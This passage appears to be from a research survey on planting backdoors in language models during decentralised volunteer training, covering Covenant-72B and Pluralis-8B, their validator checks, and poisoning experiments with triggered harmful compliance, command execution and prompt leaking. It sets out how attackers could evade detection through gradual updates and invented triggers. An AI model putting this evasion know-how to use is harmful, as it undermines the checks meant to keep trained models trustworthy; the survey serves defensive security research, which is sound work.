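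The pretrained model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. It did slightly worse than LLaMA-2-70B on several other tests.

### Sending 64 weights out of every 4,096

At 32 bits per weight, an uncompressed update to 72 billion weights would be 288 gigabytes. Covenant-72B reduces this to about 2 gigabytes with SparseLoCo, an optimiser that Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*. SparseLoCo builds on DiLoCo, but participants send only the largest changes and save the rest for later.

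Participant i computes its pseudo-gradient Δ_i(t) as in DiLoCo. It also keeps an error-feedback buffer e_i, a running total of changes it hasn't sent yet. The message it sends, s_i(t), and its new buffer are

s_i(t) = Q(Top-k(β·e_i(t−1) + Δ_i(t)))

e_i(t) = β·e_i(t−1) + Δ_i(t) − s_i(t)

Top-k keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero. Q rounds the entries that remain. The factor β is 0.95, so old entries in the buffer shrink by 5% per round. Participants then average the selected messages and apply the result to the shared weights θ in an outer step without DiLoCo's momentum. A coordinate that a participant doesn't send counts as zero for that participant in the average.

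SparseLoCo splits each weight matrix into 64-by-64 squares of 4,096 weights and applies Top-k to each square separately. In Covenant-72B, each participant sends 64 coordinates per square. Each coordinate takes 12 bits for its position (2¹² = 4,096) and 2 bits for its value. The total is 896 bits per square, about 146 times fewer than the 131,072 bits needed to send every weight at 32 bits.

Two bits can distinguish only four values. In their experiments, Sarfi and colleagues divide the range from six standard deviations below the mean to six above it into four equal bins, and replace each value with the average of its bin. At least eight in nine values always fall in the two middle bins, which cover three standard deviations on either side of the mean. So the message contains little more than which weights to move and in which direction.

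The buffer eventually lets small, steady changes through. Suppose training pushes one weight by 0.1 in every round, too small a change to rank among the 64 largest in its square. The weight's entry in the buffer grows from 0.1 to 0.195 and then 0.285, and would level off at 2.0 if the participant never sent it. The entry is likely to become large enough to send at some point.

In SparseFed, the server chooses which coordinates to apply after combining everyone's updates. In SparseLoCo, each participant chooses its own coordinates and keeps its buffer on its own machine, so the validator can't tell from the message how the participant chose them. Twenty participants whose choices don't overlap can together change 1,280 of the 4,096 weights in a square block in one round.

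Sarfi and colleagues found that compression can improve the model. With eight workers and 512 million parameters, SparseLoCo reached a loss (prediction error) of 2.70 when it sent about 3% of coordinates. DiLoCo reached 2.76 with messages 30 times as large, and ordinary training with an exchange at every step reached 2.69. They argue that SparseLoCo's buffer of unsent changes serves the same function as DiLoCo's outer momentum. When they removed that momentum, DiLoCo's loss rose to 2.87. Each participant keeps its own buffer, so when a participant leaves, its unsent changes leave too, unlike the changes in DiLoCo's shared momentum.

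### What Gauntlet measures

Gauntlet's main test is whether an update makes the model better at predicting text. The validator takes a random batch D of training text and compares the model's loss L before and after applying one participant's pseudo-gradient Δ:

score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − bΔ, D)

If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the score is 0.002. The step size b is smaller than the learning rate in the real update, because a single participant's pseudo-gradient is noisier than the average of many.

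A participant's score can vary widely from one round to the next, but the ranking of participants within a round is more reliable. The validator therefore feeds that ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, and keeps a running rating for each participant. It needs these ratings because it can't test every update. In Templar-1B, the validator tested five participants per round but combined 15 updates, so it accepted at least ten of them based on their senders' earlier results.

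Another test looks for participants who copy someone else's update or register twice and send the same one under both names. The validator assigns each participant its own data for the round and checks whether the update lowers the loss more on that data than on random data. A running average μ records the results:

μ ← γμ + (1 − γ)·sign(score on assigned data − score on random data)

The sign is +1 when the update helps more on the assigned data and −1 when it helps more on the random data. If an honest participant passes three out of four tests, its μ settles around 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A copied update has no particular connection to the copier's assigned data, so the copier's μ stays near zero.

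The test doesn't show what else a participant trained on. Lidin and colleagues let participants change their local software and use more data than they were assigned, and the payments encourage both. For part of the Templar-1B run, the model improved faster than in a comparison run with a fixed amount of data, which the researchers take as a sign that participants were doing extra work.

The validator also makes quick checks on many more participants than it can test fully. In Templar-1B, it checked that each update arrived on time and had the right format. Participants also sent two weights from each tensor (a block of weights) in their copy of the model, which let the validator estimate how many steps behind the copy was. Being more than three steps behind counted as a failure. Each failure multiplied μ by 0.75, so five in a row would cut μ to less than a quarter of its original value.

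A participant's final score is μ times its rating, and the validator combines the updates of the highest scorers. New identities start at zero, so a participant who returns under another name has to earn a place again. In Templar-1B, payment rose with the square of the difference between a participant's score and the lowest score in the group, so running one strong participant was more profitable than splitting the same hardware among several weak ones.

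Scaling limits the effect of unusually large updates. In Templar-1B, participants divided each update by its own norm before averaging, so all had the same length. In Covenant-72B, they scaled updates relative to the median norm. If five updates have norms of 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1.1 and 100, the last one shrinks to about 1. This resembles clipping, but the limit depends on the updates sent in that round rather than on a number the organisers set in advance.

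These checks test whether an update is useful on ordinary text, reflects the assigned work, arrives in order and has a reasonable size. None was designed to find a hidden behaviour. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that malicious participants may go undetected, and that one bad update may get in before its sender's score drops. In simulation, their ratings distinguished between an ordinary participant, one that processed twice as much data and one that had fallen three rounds behind. None of the three was trying to plant a hidden behaviour in the model.

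The validator also has to be trustworthy. Bittensor lets several validators score participants and requires each validator to deposit tokens, which it can lose for dishonesty. But in Templar-1B, a single validator, the one with the largest deposit, supplied both the list of selected participants and the saved copies of the model that newcomers downloaded.

### Pluralis-8B

Participants in Covenant-72B need enough hardware to train the whole model. *AGORA* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets much smaller machines help by giving each one only part of the model. Pluralis Research used it to train Pluralis-8B from 14 May to 23 June 2026, with 330 volunteer nodes over the 40 days.

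The model's 32 transformer blocks, the repeated layers that make up most of a language model, are divided into seven consecutive stages. Each worker holds a copy of one stage. Programs called trainers pass every piece of text through one worker per stage. The workers return activations, the numbers that the next stage needs as input. Gradients then travel back through the same workers in reverse order.

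Volunteers could join only the five middle stages, which have four blocks each. Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself, along with four workers in each middle stage. There were 60 places for volunteers, or about 12 per middle stage, so volunteers held roughly three quarters of the copies of those stages. Pluralis had workers in every stage and regularly saved copies of the stages, so the statement by Avraham and colleagues that no single party ever has the complete weights applies to the volunteers but not to Pluralis.

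A worker in this system applies its gradients to its own copy and never sends them to the others. To keep the copies of a stage from drifting apart, the workers average 5% of their weights every 20 steps, a different 5% each time, so each weight takes part once every 400 steps. Training continues during the averaging, and each worker then corrects the weights involved:

new weights = current weights + (average − its weights when the averaging began)

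The average gives more weight to workers that have processed more text since the last average, and each worker reports its own count. Only Pluralis's machines calculate the averages, so an unreliable volunteer can't interrupt the calculation. The published algorithm drops workers that send their weights too slowly, but it doesn't check the weights themselves.

Protection against malicious volunteers depends mainly on admission. A central service called the Authorizer checks a new machine's memory and connection, whether other machines can reach it, and whether it runs unmodified official software. It then issues a short-lived digital credential, and Pluralis can exclude a machine by refusing to renew its credential. Avraham and colleagues intend the software check to stop participants from corrupting gradients or poisoning the model. But volunteers control their own machines, so the check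 is only as reliable as the evidence the Authorizer can get from those machines.

In Pluralis's run, a newcomer's weights usually don't count in the average for its first 500 steps, or about eight hours at the run's average pace. The delay is meant to let outdated weights catch up, which is not the purpose of the similar probation that Gorbunov and colleagues propose. During the last 100 of those steps, the newcomer already processes real text and passes its results to other stages. Pluralis also kept the run closed to volunteers for the first 5,000 of about 60,000 steps.

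### Checking what passes between stages

When a model is split into stages, a dishonest worker can also send false activations or gradients to its neighbours. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), also at Pluralis Research, designed *SENTINEL* to detect this. Avraham and colleagues don't include SENTINEL in their overview of the system that trained Pluralis-8B.

SENTINEL places trusted verifiers between the stages. For each stage s, a verifier keeps a running average m of the activations that the stage's workers send:

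m(t) = βm(t−1) + (1 − β)·(average of the workers' activations at step t)

The verifier keeps a similar running average for gradients. When a worker sends new values, the verifier measures their distance from the running average in four ways, including the average difference between entries and the share of entries with the opposite sign. It flags the worker if any of the four distances is unusual compared with past ones.

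The limits depend on how much the distances normally vary. Suppose past distances have a median of 2.5 and the middle half lie between 2 and 3. With the standard factor of 1.5, the verifier flags any distance at least 1.5 away from the median, which here means 1 or less, or 4 or more. It adjusts the factor during training to keep false alarms rare. Five violations normally lead to a ban, but 100 consecutive clean steps cancel one violation. An extreme deviation leads to an immediate ban.

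Dolatabadi and colleagues mainly tested this on a language model with 600 million parameters, trained by 128 workers, a quarter of them malicious. SENTINEL caught every worker that replaced its activations with zeros or random numbers, on average within seven steps. It caught none that flipped the sign of between 1 and 30% of their gradient entries, but these attacks only raised the final loss from 3.82 to between 3.94 and 3.99. Without verification, some other attacks led to losses of 7 or more. In a model with 4 billion parameters, SENTINEL caught 69% of malicious workers, and the final loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack.

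They also prove that attackers who stay below the detection limit can shift the point training approaches by at most an amount proportional to that limit. The theorem assumes that fewer than half the workers in each stage are malicious. Both the theorem and the experiments address attacks that disrupt training, and Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors separately among the remaining threats.

SENTINEL also leaves the averaging of workers' copies to other defences. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested it with Krum and with Bulyan, and training still succeeded while 3 of the 8 workers in each stage attacked the signals between stages. The attackers in these tests didn't tamper with the averaging.

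## Experiments on language models trained by several parties

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether a dishonest participant in volunteer pretraining can plant a backdoor in a language model through the updates they send. In the closest experiment, by Dolatabadi and colleagues, malicious workers tried to ruin the training rather than plant a backdoor. Seddik and colleagues studied backdoors in a training run shared among many parties, but they used an image classifier and numerical simulations.

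The evidence on language models comes from related settings. Several groups have run shared fine-tuning with a dishonest participant. Others have planted backdoors during pretraining by poisoning the text, but in those experiments one party did all the training.

### Holding one section of the model

Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, gave their attacker a position much like a volunteer's in Pluralis-8B. They split a Llama model with 1 billion parameters into four equal sections, each held by one party, and the attacker held the second. A party in the middle never sees the text or the model's answers. The parties fine-tuned the model together on harmless conversations, but the attacker wanted the finished model to comply with harmful requests whenever they contained a trigger.

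The starting model was public, so the attacker could work out in advance how its section had to change to produce the backdoor. During the shared training, the attacker moved its section in that direction a little at a time.

The finished model gave safe answers to about 80% of harmful requests without the trigger and to 6% with it. The paper reports a 94% success rate for the attack, but the model also answered about 20% of harmful requests after fine-tuning without any attack, so the attack accounts for roughly 74 percentage points. The model's error on the fine-tuning task was almost the same as in a run without the attack.

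Ersoy and colleagues then safety-trained the model on harmful requests paired with good answers. The backdoor still worked on more than 60% of prompts. When the attacker had instead made the entire change at once, at the start of fine-tuning, safety training erased it.

Gensyn's *Backdoor in the Middle*, a summary by the company that employs several of the researchers, explains that small steps avoid disrupting the main training, while a single large change causes a spike in the model's error. That suggests why the gradual version lasted longer. A sudden change leaves one section mismatched with the other three. Training then has a large error to correct, which it can do by undoing the change. A small change barely raises the error, so training does little to reverse it, and the other sections can adapt before the next change arrives.

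Ersoy and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and timing may matter as much. The single change was made at the start, so all the later fine-tuning could weaken it, whereas the gradual attacker was still adding to its change during later training. A fairer comparison would make the single change when the gradual one is complete.

The experiment also leaves out averaging, because no honest party held a copy of the attacker's section. Each middle stage of Pluralis-8B had about 16 copies when full, and an equal average would keep about a sixteenth of one worker's change. To prepare, the attacker also needed the complete starting model, which volunteers in Pluralis-8B never had.

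### Averaging fine-tuned models

Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Cloud*, placed a single dishonest participant in geographically distributed training of three already safety-trained language models. The participant's backdoor made the shared model comply with harmful requests about 80% of the time without hurting performance on the ordinary task, and the server's checks had a detection rate of only 7%.

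*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) showed that dishonest participants could undo much of Llama 2's safety training during federated fine-tuning. Their updates were hard for the server to distinguish from honest ones. The server could repair the damage afterwards by generating safe answers with a language model and fine-tuning the shared model on them.

A backdoor can also spread without a server. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) had 16 participants fine-tune models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each participant trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model, and averaged it with its neighbours' adapters in every round. One participant's adapter made the model refuse any request containing a trigger word.

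Honest participants picked up the backdoor without training on a poisoned example. In the 7-billion-parameter model, even the worst-affected participant behaved almost normally for the first twelve rounds. Its refusal rate on triggered requests then climbed steeply to 78%, compared with 5% in a run without an attacker. The delay would make sense if honest participants have to absorb part of the backdoor before they pass it on. Across four combinations of model and dataset, the average refusal rate among the attacker's direct neighbours was between 48% and 63%.

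This attacker had large advantages. It took part in every round, and in the main experiments it ignored the adapters it received, so averaging never weakened its own copy of the backdoor.

CHORUS, a defence by Biswas and colleagues, tests an adapter's behaviour instead of how unusual its weights are. A participant runs the model with the adapter on a prompt that includes an example of a refusal, and counts how often the model copies it. With a backdoored adapter, the model copies refusals much more readily, even when the prompt contains a different trigger word from the attacker's. The participant also collects refusals that the model gives without such an example, and checks whether adding one of them to the prompt makes the model more likely to produce the same wording. Adding the refusal has little effect if the model has already memorised its wording.

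Everyone who receives the same adapter shares their results. In the main setting, the first test alone missed 10% of the attacker's adapters and the second alone missed 8%, but together they missed none. CHORUS reduced the neighbours' average to at most 2.2% and rejected no more than 4.7% of honest adapters. A detector that compares weights rejected over a third of the honest adapters and still missed up to a quarter of the attacker's.

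CHORUS works well when the defender knows what kind of behaviour to look for. It looks for refusals, so it would probably miss a backdoor that made the model recommend a particular brand. It also requires most of each participant's neighbours to be honest.

All these experiments started from a pretrained model, as did the experiments with GPT-2 backdoors and CAMOMARK's watermarks. Fine-tuning is short, so a backdoor planted during it has to survive much less training by honest participants than one planted halfway through pretraining.

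### Exchanging answers instead of weights

In some forms of shared reinforcement learning, participants send each other text rather than combining weights. Each participant has its copy of the model answer questions, shares the answers, and trains that copy on everyone's answers. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) tested this setup with models of 1.5 billion parameters and four participants, one of them malicious.

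The attack exploits the way the training method, GRPO, scores answers. If answer i to a question earns a reward r_i, its score is

A_i = (r_i − μ)/σ

where μ is the mean reward for that question and σ the standard deviation. Suppose six of twelve answers are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. Then μ and σ are both 0.5, so each correct answer scores +1 and each wrong one −1. The score applies to every word of the answer. If a correct answer begins with "All hail to the thief", training makes that phrase more likely along with the working.

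Within about 40 training steps, nearly all the honest participants' answers contained the phrase. An attempt to teach the models that 2 + 2 = 5 succeeded about 90% of the time, and an attempt to make them import an unnecessary software library succeeded just over half the time. The phrase and the library needed no special trigger, so those two are planted behaviours more than backdoors in the usual sense.

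Text is much easier to check than weights. When all participants hold the same model, each can check whether every word in a received answer was among the model's 50 most likely words at that point. This stopped the phrase and library attacks but not the false-sum attack, probably because "5" is a fairly likely mistake. A separate 14-billion-parameter model that judged the answers also stopped the phrase and library attacks. The false sum passed this check at first, but the honest participants' models unlearned it after about 50 steps.

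The judge accepted only about 75% of a set of good honest solutions. Neither check stopped an attack that taught the models to give correct but needlessly long answers. Blagoev and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the checks, for instance by writing answers designed to get past the judge.

A weight update contains no text to read, and server operators who don't know the trigger may never test an input that contains it.

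### The number of poisoned documents

Experiments with poisoned text in centralised pretraining are relevant to shared pretraining because the two can be mathematically the same. Suppose k participants start from the same weights, and each computes the average gradient g_i on an equal number of documents. If they exchange gradients after every step, the shared model follows

(1/k) Σ g_i

which is simply the gradient on all their documents together. One participant's poisoned documents then have exactly the effect they would have had in a central run. With many local steps between exchanges, as in Covenant-72B, this is only approximately true. A participant who edits its update directly isn't limited to what poisoned documents can do.

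Souly and colleagues ran the largest set of such experiments. They pretrained 72 models, with three runs for each of 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents. At every size, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor. These documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The models trained on them all produced clear gibberish after the trigger. The perplexity of their output rose by more than 200, and a rise of 50 is already noticeable.

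Tests on Pythia also found no effect of the amount of clean text. Souly and colleagues took copies of the model after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of its original training and taught each one the German backdoor. At the same learning rate, all three learned this from about four fully poisoned batches. The formula they fitted to the success rate is

success = 0.0047^(0.37^β)

For β from 1 to 4, the formula gives 14%, 48%, 76% and 90%. The paper defines β as the number of poisoned samples, but these values match the experiment only if β is the number of whole batches, each with 1,024 samples. The formula has no term for clean data.

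In an earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) instead gave the attacker a fixed percentage of the text. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Their gibberish backdoor clearly worked when 0.001% of the text, or 1 million tokens, was poisoned, but did not clearly work with a tenth of that. Souly and colleagues succeeded with 420,000 tokens and failed with 100 documents, or about 170,000 tokens. The two studies therefore put the threshold in roughly the same range, although they used different documents and Zhang, Rando and colleagues measured the backdoor after safety training.

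These are small amounts for a volunteer run. Covenant-72B trained on 1.1 trillion tokens over about 5,500 rounds, with 17 selected participants per round, or roughly 12 million tokens per participant per round. 250 poisoned documents would make up less than 4% of that.

This doesn't show that one dishonest participant could plant a backdoor in one round. When Souly and colleagues packed poisoned examples more densely into Pythia's batches, it took more of them to plant the backdoor, possibly because the model must train on poisoned data for a certain number of successive steps. Producing gibberish is also a very easy behaviour to teach. Covenant-72B is more than five times the size of their largest model, and its validator rejects some updates.

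Studies of fine-tuning also find that the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor depends little on the size of the dataset. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, using about 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples. At every size, 32 poisoned examples were enough to make the filter fail to flag harmful requests that contained a trigger. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found a threshold of about 50 examples for a different backdoor, with datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 and 8 billion parameters.

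The number of poisoned examples needed varies with the model and behaviour. In a filter based on one of Anthropic's models, 32 examples produced a backdoor that worked on 67 of 100 test requests, and 128 produced one that worked on all of them. When the 8-billion-parameter filter also had to learn to ignore near-copies of the trigger, it needed 256 poisoned examples. Doubling the clean data seems to have little effect on the number needed, but training the model to make a finer distinction can raise it a lot.

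### Fading during clean pretraining

Backdoors planted in pretraining fade slowly when pretraining continues on clean text. Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia with three different mixtures of clean and poisoned data, until the backdoor almost always made the model switch to German. They then trained each version on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. All three backdoors weakened, at different speeds. One weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. A ranking of backdoors by lifespan could therefore depend on how weak a backdoor must be to count as gone. Three mixtures are also too few to show what makes a backdoor last.

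Clean training can make a backdoor harder to discover. Just after the poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor too. With further clean training, these phrases quickly stopped working, while the real trigger lost its effect much more slowly. An attacker who poisons the model early may therefore end up with a weaker but more precise backdoor.

The approximately logarithmic fading in Pythia comes from a test near the end of pretraining, at the lowest learning rate in the schedule. Each clean step changed the model very little, so fading might be faster in the middle of a run. Clean data had a stronger effect in fine-tuning: when Souly and colleagues trained a backdoor into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and then trained the model on 100,000 clean examples, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero, however many poisoned examples they had used.

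### Survival through safety training

After pretraining, developers normally fine-tune a model on good answers and then train it to prefer the better of two answers. Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text and then put their models through both stages. Three of the four planted behaviours they tested survived.

After safety training, the gibberish backdoor still worked on up to 100% of prompts. Another backdoor made the model repeat its prompt, which might contain confidential instructions. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, it revealed more of the prompt than a handwritten attack extracted from clean models. The third behaviour that survived was a general preference, such as for one brand of printer over another, and it needed no trigger. Only the backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests had no measurable effect after the training.

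One explanation is that safety training directly contradicts that last backdoor, because it pairs harmful requests with safe answers and the backdoor has to produce unsafe ones. Safety training has no examples that counter a backdoor that produces gibberish after a strange phrase. Souly and colleagues' clean-up of the German backdoor also fits this explanation, because it used English answers to German questions, which contradicted the backdoor. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%.

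Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that their models may instead have been too weak to write coherent harmful answers. The trigger still changed the output after safety training, often into nonsense, so some trace of the backdoor remained. Ersoy and colleagues' backdoor survived training on safe answers to harmful requests, which shows that training that contradicts a backdoor doesn't always remove it. Their attacker edited the weights shortly before the safety training, whereas the pretraining attackers could only add text.

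*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested backdoors against a longer sequence of later training. Its models learned to operate a computer by typing commands, and the backdoor made them run a command the attacker chose. The experimenters pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and added preference training between the clean fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning. The table shows success rates for the more effective kind of poisoned text. A prompt counted as a success if the backdoor worked in at least one of 32 attempts.

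| Parameters | Trigger in the user's own request | Rare string in other text the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

For the largest model and the first kind of trigger, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% at the end, so the later stages left it almost unchanged. The rate had been low before fine-tuning because the model hadn't yet learned the format of requests, so a test straight after pretraining could have missed the backdoor.

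Success rose with model size in every configuration, though all three sizes were trained on the same amount of text. The paper also says that Souly and colleagues' backdoors survived fine-tuning and preference training, but the German backdoor did not survive in Souly and colleagues' own clean-up experiments, and they never put the gibberish models through such training.

Training a model to run a command after a rare string also took far more poisoned text than training it to produce gibberish. Poisoning 0.1% of the tokens, or about 500,000 documents, gave one run of the largest model a final success rate of 20.0%, nearly twice the average of three such runs. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed, the model ran the command on 1.4% of prompts.

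## Which federated results hold for volunteer pretraining

Federated attacks depend on assumptions about who takes part, what data they have and what the server can see. Bagdasaryan and colleagues expected these assumptions to hold beyond phones, and mentioned crowd-sourced training projects that accept anyone running the software, even a modified version. But they tested only small models. Without a direct test in volunteer pretraining, the best substitute is to compare each assumption with a real run. Covenant-72B is the most useful run for this because its organisers published most of the necessary figures.

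### One contributor in seventeen

In each of the 30 steps in a round, a Covenant-72B contributor trained on 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 11.8 million tokens per round. With an average of 16.9 contributors, a round covered about 199 million tokens, so 1.1 trillion tokens took roughly 5,500 rounds. (Lidin and colleagues note that some participants provided more computing power than the minimum, so the true number may be lower.)

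| | Word prediction, 2018 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in total | about 83,000 | at least 70 |
| Contributors per round | 100 | 16.9 on average |
| One contributor's share of a round | 1% | 5.9% |
| Text per contributor per round | 247 posts on average | 11.8 million tokens |
| Rounds | 10,000 in the longest run | about 5,500 |
| Rounds per participant | about 12 | up to about 1,300 on average |

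The assumption that an attacker is one among very many fails in volunteer pretraining. Covenant-72B combined at most 20 updates per round, so a single dishonest contributor would have supplied at least 5% of the average. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.01% a realistic share for attackers who can edit updates on phones. A phone also has to wait for the server to pick it at random, while a Covenant-72B participant with good scores could contribute round after round.

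Cost is the best argument that volunteer runs are still safer. An attacker can buy a phone for about $25, but a Covenant-72B participant needed at least eight data-centre processors, so controlling many participants would be expensive. Cost is a weaker obstacle to controlling just one, especially as the run paid participants for useful updates.

Organisers can't dilute attackers just by admitting more volunteers, because the model gets worse as workers are added. Sarfi and colleagues trained a 512-million-parameter model with 50 local steps per round. Across the compression levels they tried, the lowest loss was 2.78 with 8 workers, 2.80 with 16 and 2.88 with 32. Going from 8 workers to 32 would cut each worker's share of the update from 12.5% to 3.1%, which is still far above one phone's share in federated training.

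### Ordinary size, large share

Model replacement depends on the attacker being able to multiply its update. With a plain average of 17 updates, the attacker would need to multiply its own by 17. The Covenant-72B run scaled contributions relative to the round's median norm, so an update 17 times the normal length would shrink back to about normal. Boosting as the federated papers describe it shouldn't work there, although Lidin and colleagues don't report testing a boosted backdoor.

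The limit still leaves each contributor with the influence of one honest update. An attacker needs boosting only if the backdoor requires a larger change than an update of honest size makes after it is divided by 17. In the 2018 word-prediction task, the update for "pasta from Astoria is delicious" had a norm of only 0.67 before the attacker multiplied it by 80, which raised the norm to 53.3. If a backdoor in a large language model needed a change with less than a seventeenth of an honest update's norm, one round could in principle be enough. There are no published measurements of how large that change would be.

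An attacker who stays also doesn't have to succeed in one round. Equal pushes in the same direction over seventeen rounds add up to one full update, if honest training undoes none of them. At about 21 minutes per round, that takes about six hours. In experiments on image classifiers with similar shares, poisoned data from one participant in ten failed to make a classifier mislabel a sandal, while one participant in 20 planted a pixel-pattern backdoor. A share of 5.9% is therefore large enough to take seriously, but these results don't show whether it is enough to plant a backdoor in a language model.

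This protection is specific to Covenant-72B's design, since Avraham and colleagues relied mainly on admission checks for Pluralis-8B.

### Perpendicular updates don't cancel

Bagdasaryan and colleagues assumed that honest updates nearly cancel out late in training. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) provides some evidence on this for language models. The cosine similarity between workers' updates started at about 0.1, stayed near 0 for most of training and ended at about −0.1, and it was lower in larger models. So honest updates point in very different directions, as they did in the federated experiments.

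But updates at right angles to each other don't cancel. If m updates have the same length r and an average pairwise cosine of c, their average has the length

r·√((1 + (m − 1)c)/m)

For 17 updates, this gives 0.24r when c is 0 and 0.39r when c is 0.1. One contributor supplies 0.059r. When the other 16 updates are perpendicular, their sum is four times as long as any one of them. The 2018 attacker could ignore the sum of the honest updates because its own update was 100 times its normal length. Without boosting, that sum is too large to ignore, and the formula for replacing the model in one round no longer works.

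The formula also rules out the final value of −0.1 for Covenant-72B. The expression under the square root can't be negative, so the average cosine among 17 updates of equal length is never below −1/16, or about −0.06. The paper only tested increasing the number of workers from two to four.

Some evidence also suggests that honest updates become more alike at the end of training. In earlier DiLoCo runs with eight workers, similarity rose as the learning rate fell to zero, provided that every worker had a random sample of the same text. Covenant-72B's contributors also drew on a common body of text, so an attack late in training might face honest updates that are more alike. But similarity measured over billions of weights wouldn't show whether those updates counteract the backdoor in particular.

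### What shared data changes

In federated training on phones, an unusual update may come from someone with unusual data. Covenant-72B's organisers instead assigned participants sections of a public collection of web text. Lidin and colleagues designed Gauntlet assuming that participants' data would be random samples from the same source, so they expected the norms of honest updates to vary little. Sarfi and colleagues likewise consider methods for handling varied data unnecessary in this setting.

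Shared data also removes much of the conflict between security and fairness. When a phone's update changes what a federated model predicts after "peerie", the server can't check whether the phone's owner writes in Shetland dialect. In a volunteer run, a validator can look up the text it assigned and see whether that text explains the change.

Honest updates can point in very different directions even when they come from similar data, so a malicious update of ordinary length may be no further from them than they are from each other. Similar data makes updates of unusual length easier to spot, but a distance-based check can detect little else.

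Compression probably makes honest participants' updates look more different from one another than they are. Each participant sends 64 of the 4,096 weights in every block. If two participants chose at random, they would share only one weight per block on average, and their messages would be almost perpendicular however similar their full updates were. Honest participants' choices surely overlap more than that, but Lidin and colleagues don't report by how much. Covenant-72B's rules also let participants change their software and train on extra data, which adds to the variation.

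### Repeating a contributor's work

Assigning data to contributors also lets a trusted checker start from the same weights, train on the same text and compare the results. Repeating one randomly chosen contributor's work in each round would add about 5.9% to the run's computation.

The protection this gives is easy to work out. Suppose there are m contributors with equal shares, and the checker repeats the work of a of them per round. A dishonest contributor lasts m/a rounds on average, counting the one in which the checker catches it. If the bad update in that last round still gets through, the model moves by

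(m/a)·(1/m) = 1/a

full updates before the contributor is out. With one check per round, the average is one full update, however many contributors there are. Five checks would reduce this to a fifth and add about 30% to the computation. These figures assume perfect detection, permanent exclusion and no other attackers.

A contributor's message also depends on data that only the contributor has. AdamW keeps running averages of recent gradients, and the slower average in Covenant-72B retains only 1% of an old gradient after 90 steps, or three rounds, so a checker could rebuild the averages by repeating a few extra rounds. But the error-feedback buffer, where a participant stores changes it hasn't sent, takes about 90 rounds to shrink old entries to 1%. Uploading the buffer instead of rebuilding it would mean sending about 144 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which would take almost three hours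 at the upload speed of 110 megabits per second that Lidin and colleagues used in their measurements.

Exact checks would cause false alarms even without rounding differences. Gauntlet rewards participants for finding better ways to train, and an honest participant who finds one would fail a check against the standard result.

### Updates that everyone can read

The assumption that single updates are hidden fails completely in Covenant-72B. The validator can therefore apply all the checks that secure aggregation rules out.

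Saved updates would also allow an investigation after training. Keeping every selected update from the Covenant-72B run would take roughly 180 terabytes, at about 2 gigabytes per update. In Templar-1B, a participant who had fallen behind could catch up by applying the missing updates to an older copy of the model, without repeating any training. The same method should let an investigator reconstruct Covenant-72B at any round. If somebody discovered a trigger after release, the investigator could apply the saved updates one at a time and look for those that strengthened the backdoor.

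The main limitation is that a readable update is still hard to interpret. Each update changes about 1.1 billion weights, and a validator that doesn't know the trigger can't tell which input to test. Centralised training has this problem too, but there the organisation knows who wrote the training code.

In Pluralis-8B, the machines that calculated the averages received all of a worker's weights over 400 steps, but the values came from 20 different points in training.

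### Phrases that honest text contains

In the 2018 word-prediction experiment, 100 participants trained on about 24,700 posts per round. Even if every post had 64 words, that would be 1.6 million words, less than a hundredth of the text in a Covenant-72B round. A natural trigger is therefore much more likely to appear in honest text in Covenant-72B's training. A phrase that occurs once per million tokens would appear about 12 times in each contributor's text per round. One that occurs once per billion tokens would appear about 1,100 times in the whole run, or once every five rounds.

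Whether those appearances weaken the backdoor depends on the text that follows them. If the attacker wants "pasta from Astoria is" to end in "delicious", a post saying it is overpriced weakens the backdoor, while a positive review strengthens it. A single example also has little influence on a round of 199 million tokens. Rare natural triggers therefore lose some of their advantage in volunteer pretraining, but probably not all of it.

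An invented trigger such as "florbish teacup" keeps its advantage however much text the honest participants have. In support of this, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor barely changed when they added far more clean text. The attacker must still choose words that no one else uses for another purpose, and a model may break the phrase into common pieces that honest training constantly changes.

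### Weights that nobody else changes

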